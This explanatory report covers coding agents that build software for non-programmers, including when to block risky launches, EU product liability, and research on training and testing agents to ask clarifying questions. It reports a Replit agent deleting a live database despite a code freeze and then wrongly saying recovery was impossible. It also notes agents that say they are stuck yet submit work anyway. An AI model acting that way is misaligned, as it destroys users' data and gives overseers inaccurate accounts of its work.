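> I recommend keeping the page private and not sending patients the link until I fix a privacy problem. Any patient who logs in can read other patients' names, appointment times and reasons for visiting. I confirmed this with two made-up patients. It takes no special skill, so someone could easily come across it if the page goes live. After I fix it, I'll repeat the test while you watch. Because the page will hold health information, I also recommend paying a security specialist to check it before real patients use it, including who can read, change or download patient records.

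The agent puts the instruction first so that the user will do the safe thing even if she reads no further. It explains the likelihood of a break-in by saying what an intruder would need, because it has no data for calculating a percentage. An invented "3% risk" would look precise and could be badly wrong.

A specialist is worth the cost when software holds health or payment details, when the agent can't confirm its own repair, or when someone may already have broken in. A page that only lists a business's prices doesn't need one. If someone may have broken in, the user should take the page offline and call a specialist that day.

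An agent that recommends a specialist must still do its own work. Deng and colleagues observe that agents do most of the design and building, yet many still leave security review, deployment and maintenance to the user. If the user can't afford a specialist, the agent should offer a version that stores less data, such as only names and times.

### Whose risk it is

If the physiotherapist wants a private log of her own running injuries, without a password, on a laptop that only she uses, the agent should mention the risk once and then build it. Refusing would be paternalistic, because it would override her choice for her own good. She would bear any loss, and she knows better than the agent who else can get to her laptop.

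Excessive caution also causes practical problems. An agent can be wrong about a risk, and people who meet too many obstacles look for ways around them. Felt and colleagues worried that some users would switch browsers if they couldn't find the link to proceed. Similarly, a user blocked by a coding agent could take her project to a less careful one, and blocking her wouldn't have protected anybody.

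Patients never agreed to the risk, and they have little chance of spotting it. WeLiveSecurity's *Is that new (vibe coded) app safe?*, an advice page from the security company ESET, tells people to check who developed an app and look for comments about security in its reviews. A patient who did this for the booking page would find a real clinic with a good reputation, and would probably type in her medical details. Holding back the page isn't paternalism towards the owner, because the purpose is to protect patients.

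The owner could reasonably reply that a software company shouldn't overrule her, since she is a health professional who already decides how to protect patients' privacy, and a visitor could read the paper diary on her front desk. One answer is that she can see the desk and judge who might look at it, but she can't see the gap in the database. A stranger online could also copy every record in seconds, while a visitor may glimpse only one page of the diary. Her argument is stronger for risks she can see and compare with her present arrangements, such as doing without a backup.

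The case for overriding her is therefore strongest when the harm is serious, hard to reverse and likely to affect people who haven't agreed to it. Even then, the agent should block as little as possible. It could publish the clinic's opening hours and phone number while keeping the records offline, and go on helping with everything else.

Deng and colleagues recommend that unresolved risks trigger a structured block instead of a warning or code comment. They also want agents to check critical safeguards automatically before deployment, such as keeping secret files out of the published project and replacing default passwords. But a block needs good evidence, because human reviewers in their audit rejected about 8% of the flaws that had passed an automated check. An agent that blocked on every suspicion would often be wrong, so before blocking, it should try to reproduce the problem and show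 the owner the result.

A risk that she accepts for a private tool can later affect other people. If she accepts having no password on her injury log and then sends a colleague the link so that they can both track patients, her earlier decision no longer applies. The harness should record that she accepted the missing password only for private use, and raise the risk again when she tries to share the tool.

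### Actions that destroy data

An agent can also cause harm while it works, before anyone decides whether to publish. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, deleted the live database of a project by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

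The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier data would not work. He tried anyway and recovered it himself. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the loss as permanent, but Fortune's more detailed account contradicts this. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an apology and a claim that it had panicked, but that claim is weak evidence of the real cause.

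Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases, which the agent can change freely, from the live ones that customers rely on. It also improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and started building a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code.

Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Lemkin had already told the agent what not to do. If the agent has no access to the physiotherapist's live appointments while it experiments, a misread instruction can't erase them. When the agent needs to change live data, the harness should first save a copy that the agent cannot delete, then ask her about the change in terms of appointments and patients.

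If something still goes wrong, she needs a "restore yesterday's version" button that works without the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of what happened. A non-programmer might not know that recovery was possible and could start retyping her appointments from memory.

### What EU product liability law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly includes software among the products for which manufacturers are liable without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) corrected the original wording, which was "after 9 December".

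The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or comes as an online service, but excludes "mere source code". Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

If the physiotherapist's clinic is in the EU, she could count as a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who has a product designed or develops one for their own use, and "putting into service" includes a first use in the course of business, even free of charge. Her booking page would probably qualify, while her private injury log would not. The company behind the agent is the agent's manufacturer, but it is less clear whether it is also liable for what a customer builds with the agent. It may matter whether the company hosts the page and can update it.

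The directive covers few of the losses that a booking page is most likely to cause. A privacy breach alone does not create liability under the directive, although patients can seek compensation under data protection law. The directive covers lost data only if the data was not used for professional purposes, so the clinic could not claim for its deleted appointments. It does cover physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. If the page mixed up two patients' exercise plans and one of them tore a healing ligament, that patient could have a claim.

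A company that is liable under the directive can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. Lovable's customers, for example, accept responsibility for protecting their data, but that would not defeat the injured patient's claim if a court found that Lovable was a manufacturer of the page. Lovable might still try to recover some of the money from the physiotherapist.

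## Training agents to ask useful questions

Before building the booking page, asking who may read treatment notes is much less disruptive than blocking the launch later. Developers can instruct a model to ask such questions, or use a method such as CONTRA, which Fang and colleagues designed to work without training. Training could instead teach the model to ask by default, but the usual training methods tend to discourage asking.

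### Why standard training discourages questions

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) points out that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually judge only the next reply. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the physiotherapist's request. One is a finished page that lets patients cancel at any hour, and the other is a question about how late they may cancel. The page looks more helpful, and the rater can't see what the agent would have built after hearing the physiotherapist's answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this biases raters towards complete replies that presume too much.

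They also tried an existing reward model, trained on over 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to predict raters' preferences. They used its rankings of clarifying questions to train three small language models. The final answers improved for one model and barely changed for the other two.

Models also learn by imitating examples, which in coding usually pair a complete problem with a correct program. Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) argue in *ClarifyCoder* that this teaches models to write code even when the request is flawed. One model they tested, CodeQwen1.5 Chat, never asked a question on a set of problems that were all ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

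Coding agents also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on whether the program passes its tests. If nobody is there to answer questions, the model gains nothing by using a step to ask one, but it gets full marks if it guesses correctly.

Training an agent with a user who answers its questions doesn't by itself teach it to ask useful ones. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, vague bug reports and had it find the functions that needed changing. It could question a simulated user who had the full reports. When the reward counted only success, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 56.8 out of 100, but the share of sessions that required little effort from the user fell from 43.7% to 42.5%.

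### Imitating good questions

The simplest remedy is to add training examples in which the right reply is a question. For ClarifyCoder, Google's Gemini rewrote 10,000 programming problems in three ways, making them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. It then wrote questions about each rewrite, using the original problem as a reference so that the questions concerned real gaps. Wu and colleagues used the resulting 29,896 examples to train DeepSeek Coder, a small open model.

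| Measure | DeepSeek Coder | ClarifyCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Communication rate (how often it asks) | 24.1% | 63.6% |
| Good-question rate (how often it asks something relevant and helpful) | 21.3% | 51.9% |
| Correct programs on flawed problems, after any answers | 42.0% | 29.4% |
| Correct programs on complete problems | 73.6% | 74.9% |

Both question rates appear to be shares of all the problems. If so, about 82% of ClarifyCoder's questions were good, compared with 88% of the original model's, so the training made the model ask more often but didn't improve its questions. The rate of asking rose most on contradictory problems, from 2% for the original model to 49% for ClarifyCoder.

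The third row is more worrying because the trained model asked far more good questions and received answers, but then wrote fewer correct programs. This is likely because each new training example ends with a question, so none shows the model how to use the reply.

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) uses separate models to decide whether to ask questions and to write them. A small classifier rates how clear a request is. If the request is too vague, a second model writes questions, and the classifier rates the request again with the user's reply added. This repeats until the request is clear enough or the system reaches a limit. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the training data for both models. Darji and Lutellier also collected real exchanges from GitHub, but these were so noisy that they made the second model worse.

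A language model played the user, and undergraduates with two to four years of coding experience compared the results. They judged the trained model's questions more precise and focused than the untrained model's in 68% of cases. They preferred the trained model's final answers in 82% of cases, but that comparison was uneven because the other system had to answer the vague request without any further information.

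The classifier was right 73% of the time. Darji and Lutellier consider a needless question a small burden on the user, which is more plausible for a programmer at a keyboard than for a physiotherapist between patients.

### Rewarding what happens after the question

Training a model to imitate good questions teaches it their form but doesn't test whether the answers are useful. Zhang and colleagues instead judge a model's first reply after one more exchange. They simulate several users who send the same request but want different things, and score the reply by how many of them get what they wanted.

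Suppose four clinic owners ask for reminders "the day before". For Monday appointments, two of them mean Sunday and two mean Friday. An agent that chooses Sunday without asking satisfies two of the four and scores 0.5. If it asks and follows each owner's answer, it scores 1, so training favours asking. If all four meant Sunday, asking and choosing Sunday directly would both score 1. Training favours the direct reply when scores are tied, which teaches the model not to ask needlessly.

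The experiments used short factual questions, not code. Compared with the reward model for single replies, the method improved how well final answers matched what users wanted by roughly 4 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. For Meta's Llama 2, the score rose from 28.3 to 32.8.

Those versions always asked. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time and scored 24.3, not far above the 21.4 of a model that never asked. Asking also helped on unambiguous questions, which had only one accepted answer. The researchers removed any reply that stated the wanted answer outright, but the simulated users knew that answer, so their replies may still have contained hints that a clinic owner who doesn't know the technical answer couldn't give.

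Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model play out several versions of the next few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward(reply) = E[R(conversation so far + reply + future turns)]

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + rating

Length is the amount of text in the conversation, λ sets how heavily it counts, and the rating is a language model's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. As an invented example, suppose that building the booking page at once leads to a correct page in 40% of the simulated conversations, with a length penalty of 0.3. Asking first leads to a correct page in 80%, with a penalty of 0.2. If the ratings are equal, asking first scores higher, with 0.6 against 0.1 before the ratings are counted.

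One case shows how the forward-looking reward differs from ordinary rewards. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want, and the program was still wrong after the user objected. The trained model asked about such choices before writing its program, which passed every test. A judge of single replies rated the untrained model's opening reply higher because it looked more complete. A score for immediate success gave both opening replies zero, since one contained a wrong program and the other contained no program. Only the forward-looking reward scored the trained model's question clearly higher.

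On 600 coding problems, this training raised the share of tests passed from 9.3% to between 11.7% and 14.0%, depending on the training method. Instructing the model to ask questions, without this training, raised it to 11.0%. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, their satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%.

The training also made the model ask needless questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, the model trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. But it answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

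### Counting the user's effort

Later researchers have trained agents with more varied simulated users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey, describes a progression from cooperative users to vague and emotional ones, with increasingly elaborate rewards. The most relevant work for coding agents is by Sun and colleagues, who added a reward for sparing the user effort. The agent earns 0.05 if every question is easy to answer. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to investigate, for instance by reading code.

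This reward raised the share of low-effort sessions to 75.6%, with almost the same task score as training on success alone. The agent learned to ask about every vague report and seldom about precise ones. Without the effort reward, it asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible to answer.

Thirty-three people with programming experience then worked with the agents on real bug reports. They rated the trained agent 3.75 overall and the original 3.45, and considered the trained agent's number of questions about right in 79% of cases. But the trained agent fixed only slightly more problems than the original (71% against 70%) and asked more high-effort questions. Some participants complained that it kept asking for details they didn't have, even though they could see the full bug report and the correct fix.

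Training with a simulated user can also fail to help real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small assistants that differed only in the simulator used. In a study of writing tasks with 283 people, the assistant trained with a role-playing language model won 51% of comparisons against an untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. The choice of simulator made no significant difference on a separate set of coding problems, perhaps because those problems have definite answers, unlike much of the physiotherapist's request.

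### Which missing information matters

CollabLLM scores a single reply by simulating whole conversations, which takes a lot of compute when each conversation ends with an agent editing a large project. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) avoid this by first working out what makes a question useful, then rewarding those properties directly. Their system, CLARITI, is a small model that reads an incomplete bug report and writes questions before a separate agent starts on the code.

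They began with 112 reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six kinds.

| Kind of information | Example | Reports missing it | Share of total influence on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The message the program shows when it crashes | 65% | 34.0% |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 37% | 18.4% |
| Version and environment | Which version of Python is running | 3% | 16.3% |
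| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the fault | 12% | 14.3% |
| Expected behaviour | What the correct output looks like | 33% | 10.5% |
| External references | The contents of a linked document | 15% | 6.5% |

The last column comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A kind of information may help less when another kind is already present, so the method averages its contribution over every order in which the kinds could arrive:

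φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of kinds that arrived before *i*, and *v* is the agent's success rate with a given set. In an invented example with two kinds, the agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither, 40% with error information alone, 30% with expected behaviour alone and 44% with both. Error information adds 20 points if it arrives first and 14 if it arrives second, so its value is the average, 17. Expected behaviour adds 10 or 4, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full gain of 24 points.

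Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed one to three kinds of information from each of 700 reports. An agent running on Seed-OSS-36B solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports. The researchers then trained three statistical models to predict success from the kinds of information present, and measured how much each kind changed the predictions.

The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than a significant result. They report that the statistical models were over 80% accurate, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But if the agent failed on 76.3% of the reports, always guessing failure would be 76.3% accurate. The models' advantage over guessing may therefore be much smaller than reported.

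The paper is also inconsistent about which kind of information is missing most often. Its table gives the figures above, with error information missing from 65% of reports and expected behaviour from 33%. Its text swaps the two figures and uses them to argue that what people leave out most often is not what matters most. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most important, and most of that argument no longer holds.

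### What makes a question answerable

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 incomplete reports. GPT-5 then judged each question answerable if its answer was in the full report but not in the incomplete one.

An automated comparison of answerable and unanswerable questions found many small differences, which the researchers grouped into four traits. The last column adapts each trait to the booking page.

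| Trait | Answerable | Unanswerable | For the physiotherapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" | Can you send me a photo of what the patient saw? |
| Asks for something specific | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" | What time did Mr Evans's reminder arrive? |
| Keeps the scope small | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" | Which booking went wrong first? |
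| Asks for something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" | Press "cancel" on this made-up booking. What appears? |

A stack trace lists what a program was doing when it failed, and pytest is a tool for running tests. The physiotherapist could not provide information from either, so she would struggle to answer most of the questions in the "answerable" column. But the traits themselves suit her well, and they fit the earlier advice to ask about events at the clinic.

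Asking more questions did not reliably help. As the number grew, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell.

### A reward in four stages

CLARITI is based on Qwen3 8B, an open model. It first learned from 3,000 incomplete reports paired with suitable questions. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote eight sets of questions for each of 1,000 more reports, and another language model scored each set in four stages.

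1. **Non-redundancy** is 1 − (redundant questions / all questions). A question is redundant if the incomplete report already answers it.
2. **Diversity** is 1 − (similar questions / all questions). This penalises questions that repeat one another or that the model has recently asked about other reports.
3. **Answerability** is answerable questions / all questions.
4. **Relevance** is the average weight of the questions, where each question's weight depends on which of the six kinds of information it seeks.

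The final reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 in either of the first two stages earns nothing from the later ones. Without this rule, the model could ask for facts already in the report, such as an error code, and get full marks for answerability.

Suppose CLARITI asks four questions, about error information, expected behaviour, version and reproduction steps. One is redundant, which gives a score of 0.75. None are similar, which gives 1, and two are answerable, which gives 0.5. The topics have weights of 1, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.42, which average 0.65. The reward is the average of these four scores, about 0.72.

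Those weights come from one of two conflicting lists in the paper. In the other, expected behaviour has 31% of the weight of error information, instead of 58%. The paper's reported relevance scores fit the list used here, so the training probably followed the Shapley values less closely than the researchers describe.

### How well CLARITI works

The main test used 250 incomplete reports. GPT-5 simulated the user and answered questions using the full report, and the same coding agent did the work each time.

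| Source of questions | Reports solved | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
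| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI succeeded on 92 reports and GPT-5 on 89, a difference of 1.2 points that could easily be chance. The stronger result is that CLARITI, a much smaller model, did about as well with 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that it reaches 88% of the success rate with full reports, but the agent would reach more than half of that rate without asking anything. Missing information lowered the success rate by 19.2 points, and CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%.

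CLARITI seems to have chosen its questions better than GPT-5. It asked for error information in about 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. When a report described unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, while GPT-5 asked about the inner workings of the typesetting software. On another report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, and CLARITI asked no questions at all.

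Removing the answerability reward lowered success from 36.8% to 24.4%, a difference of 31 reports, which is too large to attribute to the choice of reports. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm performance by cluttering the information the agent works from. Their other results don't fully fit this explanation. GPT-5 nano had almost the same share of answerable questions as the version without the reward but solved 29.6%. For each report, GPT-5 asked roughly three questions that failed the answerability test, more than any version of CLARITI, and still solved 35.6%. The reward evidently changed something important about the questions besides the share that are answerable. Some of the drop could also come from chance differences between training runs, which only repeated runs would reveal.

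Even with CLARITI, only 37% of questions were answerable, or about one per report. Users who aren't developers could probably answer fewer, since the full reports came from people who use and write software libraries.

### A reward for non-programmers

Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the full report contains. The physiotherapist couldn't say which version of Python her page runs on, but she could immediately say whether a colleague also sees patients. If the written specification left this out, the judge would mark a question about it as unanswerable.

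A better reward would be based on evidence about which questions people like the owner can answer. Researchers could put questions to non-programmers who want an application built, then check the replies against those people's diaries and price lists, or against their answers a week later. Counting replies would not be enough, because people guess and accept suggestions. Researchers could then use the earlier calculation for deciding whether to ask to score each question by the time it is likely to save. The agent would be rewarded for asking about the owner's cancellation policy and penalized for asking her how to store passwords.

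The relevance weights would also have to change. Error information matters most when an agent is repairing an existing program, but a new booking page has no errors to report yet. Researchers could repeat the Shapley analysis on small-business applications, hiding facts such as staff roles and cancellation rules to see which omissions lead to a page the owner would reject.

CLARITI's reward also averages across questions, so one excellent question scores as well as three, even if it leaves two serious gaps unfilled. An agent for non-programmers should lose reward for each important gap it leaves that only the user could have filled. The formulas don't define a score for asking no questions, which is the right choice when a request is complete.

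The simulated user would need to know about a clinic instead of holding a specification, and would sometimes have to be unsure or wrong. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* trains agents to clarify research requests, using a simulator that gives a non-committal reply when its profile doesn't support an answer. That is more realistic than inventing a preference, but the result from Suh and colleagues suggests that the simulator should also learn from what non-programmers actually write.

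Finally, the reward has to depend on the finished software too. An agent rewarded only for asking answerable questions could learn to stop mentioning database access rules, because the physiotherapist can't answer questions about them, and then leave the rules out of the software. Hidden tests that try to open another patient's record would penalise that omission whether or not the agent had asked her anything.

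## Testing agents on underspecified requests

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a complete description and test the code it returns, so they can't show how it would handle a request like the physiotherapist's. To test this, researchers remove details from a task and record what they removed.

### The common recipe

Most tests of this kind follow similar steps.

1. The researchers take a task that comes with a full description and a set of tests that correct software passes.
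2. They remove some of the details.
3. The agent gets the shortened request. A simulated user gets the full description and answers the agent's questions from it.
4. The researchers compare the agent's questions with the list of removed details, and run the original tests on its code.
5. They repeat the task with nobody to question, and again with the full description. These runs show how much the missing details matter and how much of the loss the questions recovered.

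A full description of the booking page might say that patients can't cancel online on the day of an appointment. If the researchers remove that sentence, a good agent should ask about late cancellations, and one of the tests would check whether a patient can cancel online an hour before a visit.

*Ambig-SWE* applies this method to the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each issue and played the user, with instructions to say "I don't have that information" when the full issue didn't contain the answer. The study separately measures whether an agent notices that something is missing, whether its questions get the missing facts, and whether it then uses them.

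To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave them either the complete or the shortened version of each issue at random. Claude Sonnet 4 did best when it was told that questions were critical to success. It failed to ask questions on 18% of the shortened issues and asked needlessly on 3% of the complete ones. With a neutral instruction, it failed to ask on 44% of the shortened issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any instruction, while Llama 3.1 70B, when encouraged to ask, did so on almost every issue, complete or not.

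Question quality varied less among the better models. Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

For the last step, the researchers required the agents to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its score on complete issues, while Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The largest relative improvement over working from the shortened issue alone was 74%, comparable to solving 35% of issues instead of 20%. Answers can therefore help a lot, but the agents rarely asked unless required to. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, though the three steps are still useful for locating a failure.

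The researchers also compared their shortened issues with real ones that annotators had judged too vague. The real ones contained more error messages, code snippets and unfinished thoughts. Removing details from a finished description therefore produces a tidier request than the vague ones people write themselves.

### Measuring questions and premature coding

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, had GPT-4o make 750 programming problems unclear in three ways. It removed the goal, removed necessary conditions, or replaced a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". A scripted user gives every agent the same answers. Three measures cover the conversation:

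- **Key question coverage** is the share of the user's hidden aims that the agent's questions reach.
- **Missing premises recall** is the share of missing conditions that the agent has settled by the end.
- **Average turns to clarify** is the average turn on which the agent settled each of those conditions.

The last measure can mislead because it ignores conditions that the agent never settles. Suppose a request is missing four conditions. One agent settles three of them, on turns 1, 1 and 4, for a recall of 0.75 and an average of 2 turns. Another settles one on turn 1 and starts coding. Its recall is 0.25, but its average of 1 turn looks better. Li, Wu and Chang therefore add a combined score. It uses ReqElicitGym's formula to give fewer points for conditions settled on later turns, then divides the total by the number of missing conditions. The first agent scores (1 + 1 + 0.43) / 4 = 0.61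 and the second scores 0.25.

GPT5-Coder had the highest combined score. It settled 95% of the missing conditions, at turn 1.5 on average, often by putting several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder settled 64%, at turn 2.4 on average, because it tended to identify the next gap only after receiving the previous answer. If an agent sends the physiotherapist four questions in one message, she could answer them before her first patient arrives, but four separate messages might take her all day.

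In their first replies, the eleven agents reached between 77% and 87% of the hidden aims. Li, Wu and Chang conclude that the field has largely solved the problem of detecting ambiguity in standard tasks. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes almost the opposite. Two PhD students created its problem set, later used to test CONTRA, by removing one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. On each turn, the model had to either ask one question or return finished code.

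| Model | Questions asked per problem | Correct programs, with questions allowed | Correct programs, complete description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |

The problems were missing 1.65 details on average, so most models started coding too soon. Gemini asked enough questions, but many were not about the missing details. When one detail was missing, the best model asked about it 30% of the time. When two were missing, the best model asked about both 8% of the time. When three were missing, almost no model found them all, and a request for a booking page leaves out far more than three.

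The two studies' results differ mainly because they give agents different choices. In ClarEval, every problem is unclear and the instructions encourage questions, so an agent doesn't have to decide whether to ask. In ClarifyCodeBench, an agent can return code at any time, and most models did. Current agents are newer than the models tested, but a test that encourages questions still can't show whether an agent would ask unprompted.

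Measuring premature coding is harder than it looks. Fang and colleagues give credit for early questions with a formula like ReqElicitGym's, but a model that asks one good question and ignores two other gaps gets full marks. They therefore add a second score for the number of rounds:

score = exp(−(*n* − *K*)² / 2σ²), with σ ≈ 0.425*K*

Here *n* is the number of rounds in which the model asks a question, and *K* is the number of missing details plus one for the final round of coding. Because *n* doesn't count that final round, a model that asks one question about one missing detail has *n* = 1 and *K* = 2, so it scores 0.5. It would have to ask a second, unnecessary question to score 1. The plain count in the table is easier to interpret.

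### Gaps that appear during the work

Agents can't spot some gaps from the request alone. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half about changing existing software and half about querying databases. Each task has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent can't resolve by searching. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without saying how quick a stop must be. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request.

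The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Databases, full information | Databases, having to ask | Software, full information | Software, having to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

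Trinh and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor judgement about when to ask. That is probably right, but the scoring exaggerates the collapse because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of asking about each of four blockers will ask about all four in only about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴).

Another measure, Ask-F1, is an F1 score for the agent's questions about blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers scores 14.5%, so agents can't score well by asking about everything. A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always mean more solved tasks. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 35.6% and Claude 29.9%, but Claude solved more of them.

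Models also failed in different ways. The GPT models usually adopted a wrong assumption and never detected a gap. Claude sometimes did. In 45% of its failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. An agent that does this while building the booking page fails to pass on information the physiotherapist needs.

### Commissioning software from start to finish

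SWE-Clar, the set of 100 paid Upwork jobs described earlier, comes closer to the physiotherapist's situation because the clients wanted new software. Li and colleagues chose the jobs from 122 candidates, keeping those they could reproduce without the client's accounts and judge with automated tests, which ruled out design work. Each task has four stages.

1. **Questions.** The agent questions the simulated client for as long as it likes. The client answers focused questions but won't recite all the requirements on request. A supervisor model checks every reply before the agent sees it.
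2. **Separation.** The harness freezes the conversation and starts two independent runs from it.
3. **Understanding.** In one run, the agent answers questions about what the client wants. There are 512 questions in all, one for each requirement.
4. **Software.** In the other run, the agent builds the software without further help. It passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test.

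The two runs must be separate because a question can reveal a requirement. If the researchers asked which cancellations qualify for a refund, the agent would learn that refunds matter.

| Model | Tasks passed | Understanding score | Individual requirements passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% | $11.03 |
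| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% | $0.10 |

With only 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide. GPT-6 Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 76%, so its lead over the Claude models is uncertain. The difference between completing whole tasks and meeting individual requirements also matters to a client. Luna met 83% of the requirements but delivered fully working software on fewer than half of the tasks.

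Luna scored 6% with no questions, 49% with questions and 75% with complete requirements. Its questions therefore closed (49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 62.3% of the gap between having no questions and having complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figure is (39 − 5) / (71 − 5) = 51.5%.

Luna failed 51 tasks after asking its questions and 25 when given the complete requirements, so better questioning could prevent about half of its failures. On these tasks, giving Luna the complete requirements raised the score by 26 points, while replacing Luna with GPT-6 Astra, the best model, raised the score by 18.

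The agents could ask unlimited questions, but Li and colleagues found that the agents finished with full details of only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. These figures exclude unusually short and long conversations. The agents worked out some of the remaining requirements from the files.

Agents sometimes explained a requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the corresponding test. This happened for 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model. In one task, Luna said that the program should report an error if it received badly formed historical data. But Luna's code first converted the data into a list, which turned one kind of bad input into a valid empty list, so the program reported no error.

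The ranking of the models deserves some caution because GPT-6 Astra, which came first, also analysed the original conversations and helped write the requirements and tests. It may be better at interpreting requirements that come from its own analysis, although two human reviewers checked the tasks. This possible advantage matters less for the comparison between Luna's three conditions, which all used the same tasks.

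### Feedback while the agent works

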